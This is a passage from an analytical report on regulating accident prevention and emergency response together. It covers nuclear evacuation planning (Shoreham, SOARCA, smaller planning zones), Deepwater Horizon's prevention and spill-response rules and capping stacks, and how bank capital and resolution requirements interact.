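In the United States, one agency must judge a plant's safety and its evacuation plan together, which no body had to do in the Japanese cases. However, the agency does not necessarily calculate how accidents at a particular plant would interact with its evacuation. The off-site plan normally covers about 10 miles (16 km) around the plant for exposure to the radioactive plume, and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. The 10-mile figure comes from a 1978 analysis of large water-cooled reactors in general. Planners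 adjust the boundary for roads, terrain and population, but they do not have to base it on that plant's accident sequences.

### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant stood on the north shore of Long Island, in Suffolk County, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) was well into building the 809-megawatt reactor when the 1980 rule was adopted.

Suffolk County began writing an evacuation plan in early 1982. In February 1983 it asked the NRC to end the licensing case, arguing that the necessary preparedness "does not and will not exist". The county and the state had concluded that a successful evacuation would be impossible, according to *Suffolk Closeup*, a local opinion column in the Shelter Island Reporter. According to a 1985 NRC appeal document, no neighbouring county could take over the planning because the 10-mile zone lay either in Suffolk or on the water.

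LILCO wrote its own plan, in which its employees would do much of the work of police and other officials. Congress had allowed the NRC to license a plant based on a state, local or utility plan, a provision that CustomsMobile quotes from FEMA's rules. But the county and the state argued that state law did not let a private company perform these tasks, which included controlling access to the zone and handing out fuel to cars at the roadside. In a motion to the NRC, LILCO replied with an argument it called "realism", which was that even if the county and state were right about state law, they would respond in a real emergency.

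The NRC also required an exercise of the plan. In a January 1986 memo, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later chief justice of the United States, noted that local officials typically take part in such exercises but that Suffolk County had refused. The county had even made it a crime to play the part of its officials in a test that its legislature opposed. A federal court struck down that law in February 1986, so the county could not stop LILCO from rehearsing (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). In March 1987 an appeals court held that the county's refusal to plan was lawful (Environmental Law Reporter, *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk*, 1987).

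In November 1987 the NRC wrote the realism argument into its rules. If a government refuses to take part, a company can now obtain a licence by showing three things:

- The refusal is wholly or largely the reason why it cannot meet the planning standards.
- It has made a sustained, good-faith effort to win the government's cooperation.
- Its own plan, combined with the response to be expected from officials, would adequately protect the public.

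In judging the third point, the NRC assumes that officials would do their best to protect people, and it may presume that they would generally follow the company's plan. Opponents can rebut that presumption by, for example, producing an adequate government plan that officials would use instead. This is little help to a county that believes no plan can work, because producing an adequate one would remove the main obstacle to the licence. Several petitioners challenged the rule, but in 1988 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the presumptions in an opinion by Chief Judge Campbell.

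The NRC granted Shoreham its full-power licence in April 1989, but six weeks earlier LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to a New York state agency for one dollar. The plant never entered commercial operation. LILCO had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on it, according to *Fission Stories #74* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry. The group puts the state's estimated decommissioning cost at nearly $1 billion.

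Some of that cost came from the exception for low-power tests. LILCO ran the tests while the evacuation dispute was still open, and by March 1987 an appeals court considered a challenge to them moot (Environmental Law Reporter, *Cuomo v. NRC*, 1987). The tests made the reactor radioactive, which made it much harder to dismantle than an unused one.

A local government's refusal to plan can help show whether an evacuation would work, because county officials know their roads and would have to run it. But a county might refuse despite good roads because it opposes nuclear power, or agree despite bad ones because it wants the tax revenue. The 1980 rule gave the NRC no good way to tell these cases apart, since a refusal left it without a government plan to examine.

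The realism rule removed the formal veto but also weakened the test. Officials probably would try to help in an emergency, but that is better evidence that protective measures *will* be taken than that they *can* be. Police officers who have never practised the company's traffic plan are likely to carry it out more slowly than officers who have. The rule does tell the NRC to judge the expected response case by case, so a company still has to show more than officials' good intentions.

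Shoreham also shows the harm in deciding late. The plant's location largely determined whether people could get away, and LILCO chose it years before anyone ruled on the evacuation. Refusing the plant at the start would have saved billions of dollars, and approving it then, with the county's agreement, might have saved the plant. Companies can now ask the NRC to review complete emergency plans when they apply for an early site permit, but they do not have to.

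### Measures of plant safety that assume an evacuation

Tying a licence to an off-site plan does not provide a way to measure prevention and response together. Engineers describe a reactor's safety mainly by two frequencies. *Core damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage the reactor's fuel. *Large early release frequency* is the expected number per year in which a large amount of radioactive material also escapes before people living close to the plant have effectively evacuated. In its guidance on changes to operating plants, the NRC uses guideline values of 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 per year for large early release. At a plant exactly at both values, one in ten core damage accidents leads to a large early release.

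Large early release frequency depends on the off-site plan as well as the reactor, because a release counts as early only if it begins before the people nearby can leave. Suppose two identical reactors each have a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year. In 5% of core damage accidents, a large release begins within four hours of the first warning, and in another 20% it begins between four and nine hours after the warning. If the people near the first reactor can leave in four hours, only the 5% count as early, and the large early release frequency is 0.25 in 100,000 per year. If the people near the second need nine hours, 25% count as early, and the frequency is 1.25 in 100,000 per year. The first reactor is then well below the guideline value, and the second exceeds it.

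An analyst can avoid this by counting every release within, say, four hours as early, whatever the site. But that assumes a four-hour evacuation. The assumption is most likely to fail when an earthquake damages both the plant and the roads, because releases that would normally come after the evacuation would then come during it.

For new designs the NRC has used a different measure, large release frequency, with a goal of no more than 1 in a million per year. This measure does not depend on evacuation, so it gives a cleaner test of prevention. But it counts a release two days after the first warning the same as one two hours after it, even though people nearby would have much more time to evacuate in the first case.

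### Following an accident from the core to the public

Neither frequency measures how many people an accident would harm. To estimate that, analysts have to trace the accident from the first equipment failure through the release to the doses people receive. The NRC did this for selected accidents in its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA). According to an NRC brochure, the project took account of improvements in plants, operator training and emergency preparedness that were missing from earlier studies.

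*State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (Chang, Schaperow and colleagues, 2012) studied Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which has reactors similar to those at Fukushima Daiichi, and Surry in Virginia, which has a different design. Most of the modelled accidents begin with an earthquake that cuts off the plant's power. The team modelled each accident with and without the successful use of emergency measures such as portable pumps. One computer program simulated the damage to the reactor and the release, and a second simulated the spread of the plume and the movement of people. In the model, 99.5% of the population within 10 miles evacuated and 0.5% refused to leave. Some people beyond 10 miles also left, without being ordered to.

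In one sequence at Peach Bottom, batteries keep some cooling equipment working for a few hours after the earthquake and then run down. The team estimated that this would happen about 3 times in a million years. If the emergency measures failed, the release would begin about 20 hours after the earthquake, by which time nearly everyone in the zone would have left. An average person living within 10 miles would then have about a 9 in 100,000 chance of dying from a cancer caused by the accident. Multiplying this chance by the frequency of the sequence gives a risk of about 3 in 10 billion per year, thousands of times lower than the NRC's safety goal of 2 in a million. The risk of death from acute radiation sickness was essentially zero in every sequence.

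Much of the remaining cancer risk came from low doses to people who later returned home. The team also modelled an evacuation in which the earthquake had damaged bridges and slowed traffic. The results changed little because the releases came so late. The Mito and Sendai rulings lacked this kind of conditional estimate.

But the study does not give the total risk of either plant, because it covers only selected accident sequences and treats accidents in one reactor at a time, whereas three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi. It also reports mainly the risk to an individual, which can be small even when the total harm is large. For example, if 5 million people each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, about 1,000 will die. The total is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing the accident, though a resident deciding whether to worry will find the individual risk more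 useful. Lyman (2011), in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident*, drew attention to a 2010 draft in which one accident caused nearly 1,000 cancer deaths within 50 miles, on average, despite early evacuation. Most people within that distance live outside the zone that the evacuation plan covers.

### A smaller zone for a safer reactor

If an analysis shows that a reactor is unlikely to release much radiation, its owner can argue for a smaller planning zone. In 2023 the NRC accepted this argument for small modular reactors and for reactors that use a coolant other than ordinary water. Under the new rule, section 50.160, the owner works out where a person could receive more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) within 96 hours, taking into account the likelihood of accidents, the size and timing of releases, and the weather. That dose is roughly three years of natural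 background radiation. The zone is the area where doses could exceed 1 rem and people would need prompt protection planned in advance. If the zone does not extend beyond the site boundary, the NRC does not require an approved off-site plan or FEMA's findings about one.

A further rule, Part 53, followed in March 2026. It offers developers an optional route to a licence that gives a larger role to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents happen and how severe they are. The lawyer Tison Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes the assessment as central both to deciding which equipment needs the strictest treatment and to emergency planning. Part 53 keeps the requirement of reasonable assurance (CustomsMobile, 2026), but the same estimates can now influence both how strong prevention has to be and how far the response has to reach.

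The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would go further and open section 50.160 to reactors of every type and size. The zone would usually have a radius of 2 to 10 miles, but for reactors below 300 megawatts of thermal power it could end at the site boundary. Applicants would no longer submit state and local plans, but they would have to coordinate with the governments concerned and describe their contact with them. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

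The main argument for smaller zones is that money spent rehearsing an evacuation that nobody is likely to need could do more good elsewhere. The savings from the 2023 rule were modest, though. Morgan Lewis' *From Prescriptive To Performance-Based*, a law firm's summary of the draft, gives the NRC's estimate as $8 million to $14.9 million for the agency and the industry together. Developers may value those savings less than being able to build closer to customers without depending on a reluctant county.

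Evacuation can also do harm, particularly to old and sick people. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* reports that in 2025 the NRC said it would consider a rule to ensure that protective actions are likely to do more good than harm. The agency also acknowledged research linking long displacement to extra deaths. If officials have several hours and good measurements, they may protect people better by working out where the danger is than by evacuating a zone drawn years earlier. The NRC also argues that emergency crews can extend their response beyond the planned zone if necessary.

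Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to the 2023 rule because he thought the NRC was taking the safety of new reactors "on faith". He also cited FEMA's concerns. Common Dreams' *Expert Warns US Nuclear Agency's 'Reckless' New Rule Will Weaken Emergency Safety* quotes his warning that developers could build reactors in crowded areas where a timely evacuation might be impossible.

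The product rule shows the effect of underestimating how often a reactor will have a release. Suppose an older reactor has a release once in 100,000 years, and that a release causes 100 units of harm without an off-site plan and 25 with one. With the plan, its expected harm is 0.00025 units a year. A new reactor of the same size has an estimated release frequency of once in a million years. Even without a plan, its expected harm is only 0.0001 units a year, so the plan seems unnecessary. But if the estimated frequency is ten times too low, the expected harm without a plan is actually 0.001, four times that of the older reactor with one. Releases would be more frequent than expected, and the same error would have led to the removal of the plan that reduces their harm.

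Suppose the new reactor is also a tenth of the size, so a release can cause only 10 units of harm. If the frequency estimate is ten times too low, expected harm without a plan is still 0.0001. Giving credit for a small reactor is therefore safer than giving credit for an unlikely accident. Inspectors can check how much fuel a reactor contains, and its power limits how much short-lived radioactive material it can hold, but nobody can observe a once-in-a-million-years frequency. A slow accident deserves some credit too, since it gives people more time, though the estimate of that time depends on a model of the accident. The 2023 test combines all three factors in one calculation, so a small zone may reflect a small reactor, a slow accident or a low estimated probability.

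The argument from size does not support a smaller zone for large reactors. For these, the NRC cites SOARCA and several later studies. SOARCA's low health risks come from a model in which almost everyone within 10 miles evacuates, so it would be circular to use them to show that people between 2 and 10 miles away need no evacuation plan. The NRC mostly avoids this by citing SOARCA for the size and timing of releases, which do not depend on where people go. To complete the argument, though, analysts would have to model the same accidents with an unplanned evacuation beyond 2 miles, including after an earthquake, and compare the doses.

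The NRC also says that its smaller zones match international standards, which recommend a precautionary zone of 3 to 5 km for large reactors. Japan's inner zone, which people leave before a release, is comparable, but Japanese plans extend to about 30 km. The American proposal would require emergency plans to describe suitable actions beyond the zone, but without reviewed local plans it is harder to know whether anyone could carry out those actions.

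Other parts of the proposal would rely on similar estimates. The NRC would still prefer thinly populated sites but would allow reactors in denser areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. A low accident estimate could then lead to a smaller zone with more people living just outside it. Fewer outsiders may be able to notice an error. In November 2026 the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the accompanying notice says the panel's reviews do not cover off-site preparedness. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

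The proposal would also change the veto that Suffolk County used. If a new plant's emergency planning zone lay within the site boundary, no county plan would be required, so local governments would lose much of their power to block the plant by refusing to plan. The owner of an existing plant could ask for a smaller zone only after the state, local and tribal governments concerned had agreed, which would give local governments the power to keep a plan they already have.

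### Two views of defence in depth

The dispute over zones reflects an older disagreement about why a plant should have several layers of protection. In 1999 a group from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards named the two positions *structuralist* and *rationalist*. Structuralists require certain layers whatever the calculated risk, because the calculation may have left something out. They ask what would happen if each layer failed, and they want another behind it. Rationalists first calculate the risk and its uncertainty, then add layers where either is too high.

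A structuralist would keep an off-site plan for any reactor that could seriously harm its neighbours, but that principle doesn't determine whether the zone should extend 2 miles or 10. A rationalist can use risk estimates to set the distance and to identify when an evacuation would hurt more people than it saved. However, the uncertainty in a risk estimate covers only what the analysts thought to include. Before 2011, a calculation that left out a sufficiently high tsunami would have produced a low estimate of risk with a narrow range of error.

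The 1999 group suggested combining structuralist requirements for the main layers with rationalist methods for deciding how much to put into each. For emergency planning, that could mean keeping a basic off-site capability at every reactor whose worst release could cause serious harm outside the site, including officials who know their roles and a tested way to warn people. Calculations would determine how far from the reactor detailed evacuation plans should extend. The regulator could repeat the calculations assuming releases ten times more frequent than estimated, and check whether the smaller zone still looked acceptable.

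The NRC's proposal for reactors below 300 megawatts fits neither view well. It would not require the off-site layer, and it would let applicants use an emergency planning zone that ends at the site boundary without doing their own extensive analysis, because the NRC considers its existing studies sufficient for the whole class. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the claim that crews could extend the response beyond the zone if necessary. Exercises could test that claim only if they included people outside the site boundary.

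## Deepwater Horizon: rules for the well and rules for the spill

In April 2010 one US agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in the Department of the Interior, had to approve both spill prevention and spill response for offshore oil wells. It issued drilling permits and approved companies' response plans. It also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue. On 20 April, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well, in 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres) of water off Louisiana, and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Eleven workers died. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

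### Two approvals from one agency

MMS regulated drilling under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act. Its rules covered the steel casing that lines a well, the cement around the casing, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency. MMS reviewed spill response plans under a different law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Each company's plan had to estimate its worst-case discharge, the largest spill it might cause, and describe where the oil would go and how the company would respond.

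The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster, reported in 2011 that the response plans had received little scrutiny. MMS did not routinely send them to other agencies for comment, and its own environmental reviewers saw only a few. The public could not read the plans even after MMS had approved them.

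The Coast Guard would lead the response to a large offshore spill, but it had no say in approving operators' spill response plans. With other federal and state officials, it wrote separate plans for each stretch of coast. The U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011) found that these coastal plans left out worst-case discharges from offshore wells. Some sections still read "To Be Developed" after more than a decade of planning. The review also found that BP's approved plan for Macondo met the government's standards for responding to a worst-case discharge, but meeting those standards was no guide to what happened.

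The two agencies also divided the work during the emergency. MMS officials checked BP's procedures for working on the well, and a Coast Guard admiral gave final approval, according to *Stopping the Spill*, a working paper by the commission's staff. MMS had at most four or five people in Houston following the work of BP's engineers. They looked for safety hazards and breaches of regulations, but did not judge whether an operation was likely to succeed. When senior Interior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

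### How the prevention layers failed

The top event at Macondo was the uncontrolled flow of oil and gas out of the well. In testimony to Congress, the National Commission's co-chairs, Bob Graham and William Reilly (2011), traced it to failures in the cement, a pressure test, the crew's monitoring and the blowout preventer, in that order. The details below come mostly from the commission's chapter on the blowout.

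BP had finished drilling and was closing the well so that another rig could later bring it into production. Its contractor Halliburton pumped cement into the bottom to seal off the oil and gas, but the seal failed. Halliburton's laboratory tests had suggested the cement mixture was unstable. Halliburton's modelling had also called for 21 centralisers, devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly, but BP used six. A BP engineer wrote of that decision, "Who cares, it's done, end of story." The commission could not establish that the missing centralisers caused the failure. But BP had a team on the rig that could have checked the cement, and sent the team home without running the check.

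The next safeguard was a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches whether it rises again, which would mean something is leaking in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew and BP's managers on the rig explained this away and relied on a second pipe, where the reading stayed at zero. MMS did not require the test, and neither its rules nor the industry's written standards explained how to interpret the result.

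The crew then began replacing the heavy drilling mud in the upper part of the well with seawater, which removed some of the weight holding back the oil. Pressure readings showed a problem from about 9 p.m., but nobody recognised it until mud spilled onto the rig floor about 40 minutes later. The first explosion came at about 9:49.

That left the blowout preventer, which had only one device that could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well, the blind shear ram. It did not seal the well. Det Norske Veritas, the Norwegian firm that examined the equipment for the government, concluded that the drill pipe had buckled and moved off centre, so the blades could not cut it cleanly. Because the crew had noticed the flow late, the well was already flowing hard when the blowout preventer had to close.

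These layers were far from independent. Someone who believes the cement is sound has a reason to look for an innocent explanation of a strange pressure reading, and someone who believes the well has passed its pressure test has less reason to watch the gauges. The commission blamed systematic failures of risk management at BP, Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean, including missed warnings and unshared information. This was a common-cause failure among people, and an inspector checking each piece of equipment could easily have missed it.

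### What BP's spill plan promised

BP's regional response plan for the Gulf was 582 pages long. The Associated Press found in *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* that the plan, dated 2009, named as a wildlife expert a professor who had died in 2005. The plan also gave wrong telephone numbers for other specialists and listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them lives there. The commission found that BP had copied the text about these animals from government web pages about wildlife elsewhere.

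These mistakes matter mainly as evidence that neither BP nor MMS had read the plan as something they might have to use. Correcting the mistakes would not have stopped much oil.

BP's estimate of how much oil it could recover was a more serious error. According to the commission's full report, BP claimed access to vessels that could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. The well was releasing about 60,000 barrels a day in early May, so the claimed capacity was about eight times the flow. Government scientists later estimated that skimmers, which collect oil from the surface, recovered about 3% of the oil.

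The official formula for recovery capacity is part of the explanation. A company took the manufacturer's pumping rate for each skimmer, multiplied it by 24 hours and counted 20% of the result. A skimmer rated at 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counted as 4,800 barrels a day. Counting only 20% allowed for bad weather, darkness and other problems, but the formula did not account for how much oil the skimmer would encounter. Oil rising from a deep well spreads into thin, scattered patches, so a skimmer can spend most of its time collecting water or looking for oil. The National Commission concluded that the capacity in the industry's plans did not exist.

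The government estimated that the well released 4.9 million barrels of oil. BP disputed this, and in 2015 a federal court put the total at 4 million. Based on the government's estimate, skimmers recovered about 150,000 barrels. Doubling that would have removed as much additional oil from the sea as stopping the well less than three days earlier would have kept out. BP captured about 800,000 barrels at the seabed with devices that it built during the emergency and that the response plan had not included.

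The Coast Guard's own capacity to respond to spills had also declined. Its reviewers attributed this partly to its growing security duties and partly to the success of prevention. Large spills had become rarer after 1990, so fewer officers had experience of one, and officials came to think they needed fewer resources. An estimate that holds response quality fixed while prevention improves would miss this effect of prevention on response.

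### Eighty-seven days to close the well

BP's exploration plan named only one way to stop a blowout, which was to drill a relief well. A relief well is a second well that meets the first deep underground, so that engineers can pump in mud and cement. BP's chief operating officer for exploration and production expected drilling one to take about 100 days. The only faster method anyone had ready was to close the blowout preventer, which had just failed.

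| Method | Dates in 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the blowout preventer with underwater robots | 21 April to 5 May | Did not seal the well |
| Steel dome over the larger leak | 6 to 7 May | Clogged before it was in place |
| Tube inserted into the broken pipe | 16 to 25 May | Collected about 22,000 barrels |
| "Top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well | 26 to 28 May | Did not overcome the flow |
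| Smaller cap over the cut pipe | From 3 June | Collected part of the flow |
| Capping stack, a new set of valves on top of the old one | 12 to 15 July | Stopped the flow |
| Relief well | 2 May to 19 September | Sealed the well permanently |

The robots lost time because Transocean had changed the blowout preventer's plumbing without properly recording it. Engineers spent nearly ten days trying to close one ram through a panel that operated a different ram, one that could not have stopped the flow. The steel dome failed because gas from the well met cold seawater and formed hydrates, an icy slush that blocked the opening and made the 98-ton dome float. BP had said that the dome would capture about 85% of the oil, but the ship above could process at most 15,000 barrels a day, a quarter of the actual flow. The government's official estimate at the time was 5,000 barrels a day.

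The well's design also made the leak harder to stop. BP had fitted the casing with discs that would burst under high pressure, to protect the well during later production. After the blowout, engineers feared that some discs had already burst. If so, closing the well from above might push oil out through the casing, into the rock and up through the seabed, where no cap could stop it. The National Commission found that BP had not considered this risk when it designed the well. MMS had approved the well without asking about it.

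The industry was capable of building a capping stack. BP built one in under three months while trying several other methods, and it spent whatever was necessary. One contractor told the commission's staff that BP bought a machine shop when it could not get its work moved ahead of other orders there. If a suitable stack had been ready and BP had installed it within three weeks, roughly three-quarters of the oil would have stayed underground. That estimate is rough because crews would still have had to clear the wreckage, find the right place to attach the stack and decide whether the casing could take the pressure.

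Nobody had built one earlier because neither set of MMS rules required one. The drilling rules relied on the blowout preventer to stop a blowout. The response-plan rules relied on skimmers, floating barriers and chemical dispersants to deal with oil already on the water, but neither set addressed the flow from the seabed. The reviews also didn't require anyone to ask what would happen if the blowout preventer failed at Macondo. An MMS official who did ask would have found that one document described a relief well that would take months and the other listed an implausible skimming capacity.

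### Capping equipment as a condition of drilling

In November 2010 Interior issued a notice telling operators to show that they could get and deploy equipment to contain a blowout at the surface and on the seabed. The commission went further, recommending that each application for a drilling permit show that the containment equipment was ready to deploy and would work with that particular well.

Interior's 2016 rule on well control, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, put much of this into the drilling regulations. Under the current version in eCFR, a company drilling from a floating rig must work out whether it could close the well completely without oil breaking through the seabed. If it couldn't, it must have equipment to cap the well and carry the remaining flow to ships. Interior must approve the company's containment capabilities before issuing the drilling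 permit, so permission to drill now depends partly on the ability to respond, as a reactor licence does. Companies must test the working parts of capping stacks every quarter and pressure-test them twice a year. They must keep the other containment equipment available for inspection at all times, according to the rule's text in FindLaw's *What are the source control, containment, and collocated equipment requirements*.

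This is the clearest case so far of regulators requiring engineers to cover both prevention and response in one analysis. The engineer has to assume that the blowout preventer has failed, then work out what would happen to the casing, the discs and the rock when someone closed the well from above. BP had to work this out for the Macondo well during the spill.

Regulators have also tested the equipment at sea. In July 2012 Shell and the Marine Well Containment Company, a consortium set up by oil companies after the spill, lowered a capping stack through nearly 7,000 feet of water onto a dummy wellhead and pressurised it. *Subsea Capping Stack Technology Requirements* (2016), a consultants' study published by Interior's safety bureau, BSEE, reported "great strides" in the industry's ability to respond since Macondo. It also included more specific draft regulations for capping stacks and a list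 of violations for inspectors to look for, which suggests that the existing rules left gaps.

The 2012 drill showed that crews could find the equipment, transport it and attach it in deep water. But no oil or gas was flowing from the dummy wellhead, no wreck lay beside it, and the casing was not a concern. Capping is therefore likely to fail less often in such drills than after a real blowout. The main evidence that a capping stack works on a flowing deepwater well comes from Macondo, where engineers had almost three months to prepare. Companies also share a small number of stacks, which is economical if blowouts happen one at a time. A hurricane that damaged several wells would increase demand for those stacks while keeping the ships in port.

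The reforms did less to connect the capping equipment with the rest of the response. The commission had recommended that the Coast Guard, the Environmental Protection Agency and the government's ocean agency, NOAA, review and approve companies' spill plans alongside Interior, but approval stayed with Interior. That matters because the amount of oil the Coast Guard must handle depends mostly on how quickly the company can cap the well. A plan for 20 days of flow needs different ships, staff and storage from a plan for 90.

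### Splitting the regulator and putting it back together

Interior broke up MMS in 2010 and 2011. One office took over revenue collection. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took safety and enforcement. The aim was to keep officials who wanted more drilling from having power over those who enforced safety rules.

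In the split, BSEE inherited both the drilling rules and the spill response plans, so one agency still had charge of prevention and response, as in 2010. Whether it brought the two together still depended on how its staff worked. In 2015 ABS Consulting's *Evaluation of the Collection and Application of Risk Data*, a review that BSEE had ordered, found that the bureau handled incident reports, inspections and new regulations in a "largely independent and ad hoc manner" and did not share lessons among them. BSEE also collected less information than some other regulators about unreliable equipment and near misses, events in which safeguards fail but serious harm does not follow. It would need such information to estimate conditional failure probabilities.

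On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum ordered BOEM and BSEE to merge into a new Marine Minerals Administration, leaving revenue collection separate. Interior argues in the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that the two bureaus had duplicate management and computer systems, and that one agency can consider safety and the environment together from leasing to the removal of old platforms. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, supports the merger, according to *Oil & Gas Journal* (2026).

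Interior also states that reviews of the disaster blamed mistakes by companies and not the organisation of MMS. The commission did trace the immediate causes to BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but it also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure to protect its independence and expertise.

Critics of the merger have focused on that independence. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists object that the merger reverses key reforms made after the spill. Lawmakers wrote to Congress's auditors asking them to investigate, in a letter reproduced by Rep. Huffman's office in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. In the letter, they asked whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety. They also questioned why Interior proposed to cut the two bureaus'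 combined staff by 20% while giving the new agency more work, including leasing for seabed minerals.

The industry has a good case that it can respond far better than in 2010. In an account of its lessons written for regulators, BP said its aim was an industry that could respond quickly to a spill of any size from an offshore facility. Capping stacks and the rules on access to them are progress towards that aim. Critics worry that officials won't check the companies' claims when doing so would delay drilling, and the commission's evidence on MMS gives them reason to worry.

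BOEM checks how much oil a well might release, and BSEE judges whether the company could contain it. The merger could help with part of the problem by putting the people who do this work under one director. But MMS also had one director over both jobs in 2010, and it still approved a well and a spill plan that did not fit together. The cut in staff may matter more than the merger, because someone has to compare the well design, the capping equipment and the spill plan, and MMS had few people who could.

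The new director must report on safety and inspection measures by July 2027. Burgum's order states that the existing regulations remain in force, and it lists reforms to well control, blowout preventers and inspections. It does not mention capping equipment or spill response plans, or instruct the director to test them together.

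## Banks: rules to prevent failure and rules for handling it

Bank regulators measure much of prevention and response in money on the same balance sheet, so their overlap is easier to calculate for banks than for reactors or oil wells. After governments rescued failing banks with public money in the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators wrote two sets of rules. Capital and liquidity rules make a bank less likely to fail. Resolution rules let authorities wind down a failed bank or give it new capital at its investors' expense.

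The top event occurs when authorities judge that a bank cannot continue operating. Unlike a blowout, it is partly a decision, and a breach of either set of rules can prompt it.

### The two rulebooks

A bank's *equity* is the value of its assets minus its debts. It belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses first. Capital rules require a minimum amount of equity in proportion to the riskiness of the bank's assets, so a safe mortgage requires less equity than a risky business loan. Banks must also hold *buffers* of equity above the minimum, which they may use in bad times. A bank that uses its buffers must limit dividends and bonuses, and one that falls below the minimum may lose its licence. A cruder rule, the leverage ratio, sets a minimum for equity in proportion to total exposures, in case the risk estimates are wrong. Liquidity rules require enough cash and easily sold assets to pay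 customers who withdraw their money.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, wrote the standard for resolution that the G20 countries endorsed in 2011. In *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), it describes resolution as managing a failed institution to limit the damage to the financial system and public funds. The main tool for the largest banks is *bail-in*. Over a weekend, the authority wipes out the shareholders and converts bonds into new shares. The bondholders then own the bank, and it reopens with fresh equity. This works only if the bank has enough debt that can be converted, so resolution rules also require a minimum total of equity and such debt, which the European Union calls MREL.

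| | Capital and liquidity rules | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (banking union) | European Central Bank for large banks, national supervisors for smaller ones | Single Resolution Board for large banks, national authorities for smaller ones |
| United Kingdom | Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England | Bank of England |
| United States | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Mainly the FDIC |
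| Switzerland | Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) | FINMA |

The rules for preventing bank failure and the rules for handling it are most separate in the EU, where different institutions apply them under different laws, although the institutions must consult each other when they use their powers. But even a single authority that applies both sets of rules can do so without checking how they interact.

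### Counting the same equity twice

Consider an invented bank with this balance sheet:

| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and other assets | 400 | Deposits and ordinary debt | 380 |
| | | Convertible debt | 6 |
| | | Equity | 14 |

The capital rule requires equity of 8, plus a buffer of 4 for bad times. The bank has 14, so it has 2 to spare. The resolution rule requires equity and convertible debt together worth 5% of total exposures, or 20. The bank meets it exactly, with 14 of equity and 6 of convertible debt.

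Now suppose the bank loses 1 on bad loans. Its equity falls to 13, which still satisfies the capital rule without using any of its buffer. But its equity and convertible debt now total 19, which is too little to meet the resolution requirement, since that requirement has hardly changed.

To comply again without raising money, the bank would have to cut its exposures to 380 by shedding 19 of assets after a loss of 1. Regulators introduced buffers partly so that banks could absorb losses and keep lending in a recession. Cutting the buffer requirement from 4 to zero wouldn't help this bank, because the resolution rule would still require all its equity.

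More convertible debt would solve the problem. If the bank replaced 6 of its ordinary debt with convertible debt, its equity could fall from 14 to the minimum of 8 and the total would still be 20. Raising 6 of new equity instead would also let the bank absorb a loss of 6, but the bank would then break the resolution rule as soon as its equity fell below 14, with the buffer still unused. So a bank with an unusable buffer can still absorb losses if it has enough spare equity, but no regulator can require it to hold spare equity.

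Double counting can also weaken the response. Suppose losses use up all 14 of equity before the authorities act. Converting the 6 of debt gives the reopened bank 6 of equity, which is below the minimum. With 12 of convertible debt, it would reopen with 12 of equity, enough for both the minimum and the buffer.

Equity can reasonably count towards the resolution requirement, because part of the requirement is meant to absorb the losses that cause a bank to fail, and equity does that. The problem is that the bank must meet the whole requirement at all times, including while it is taking those losses.

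### How much of the buffer banks can use

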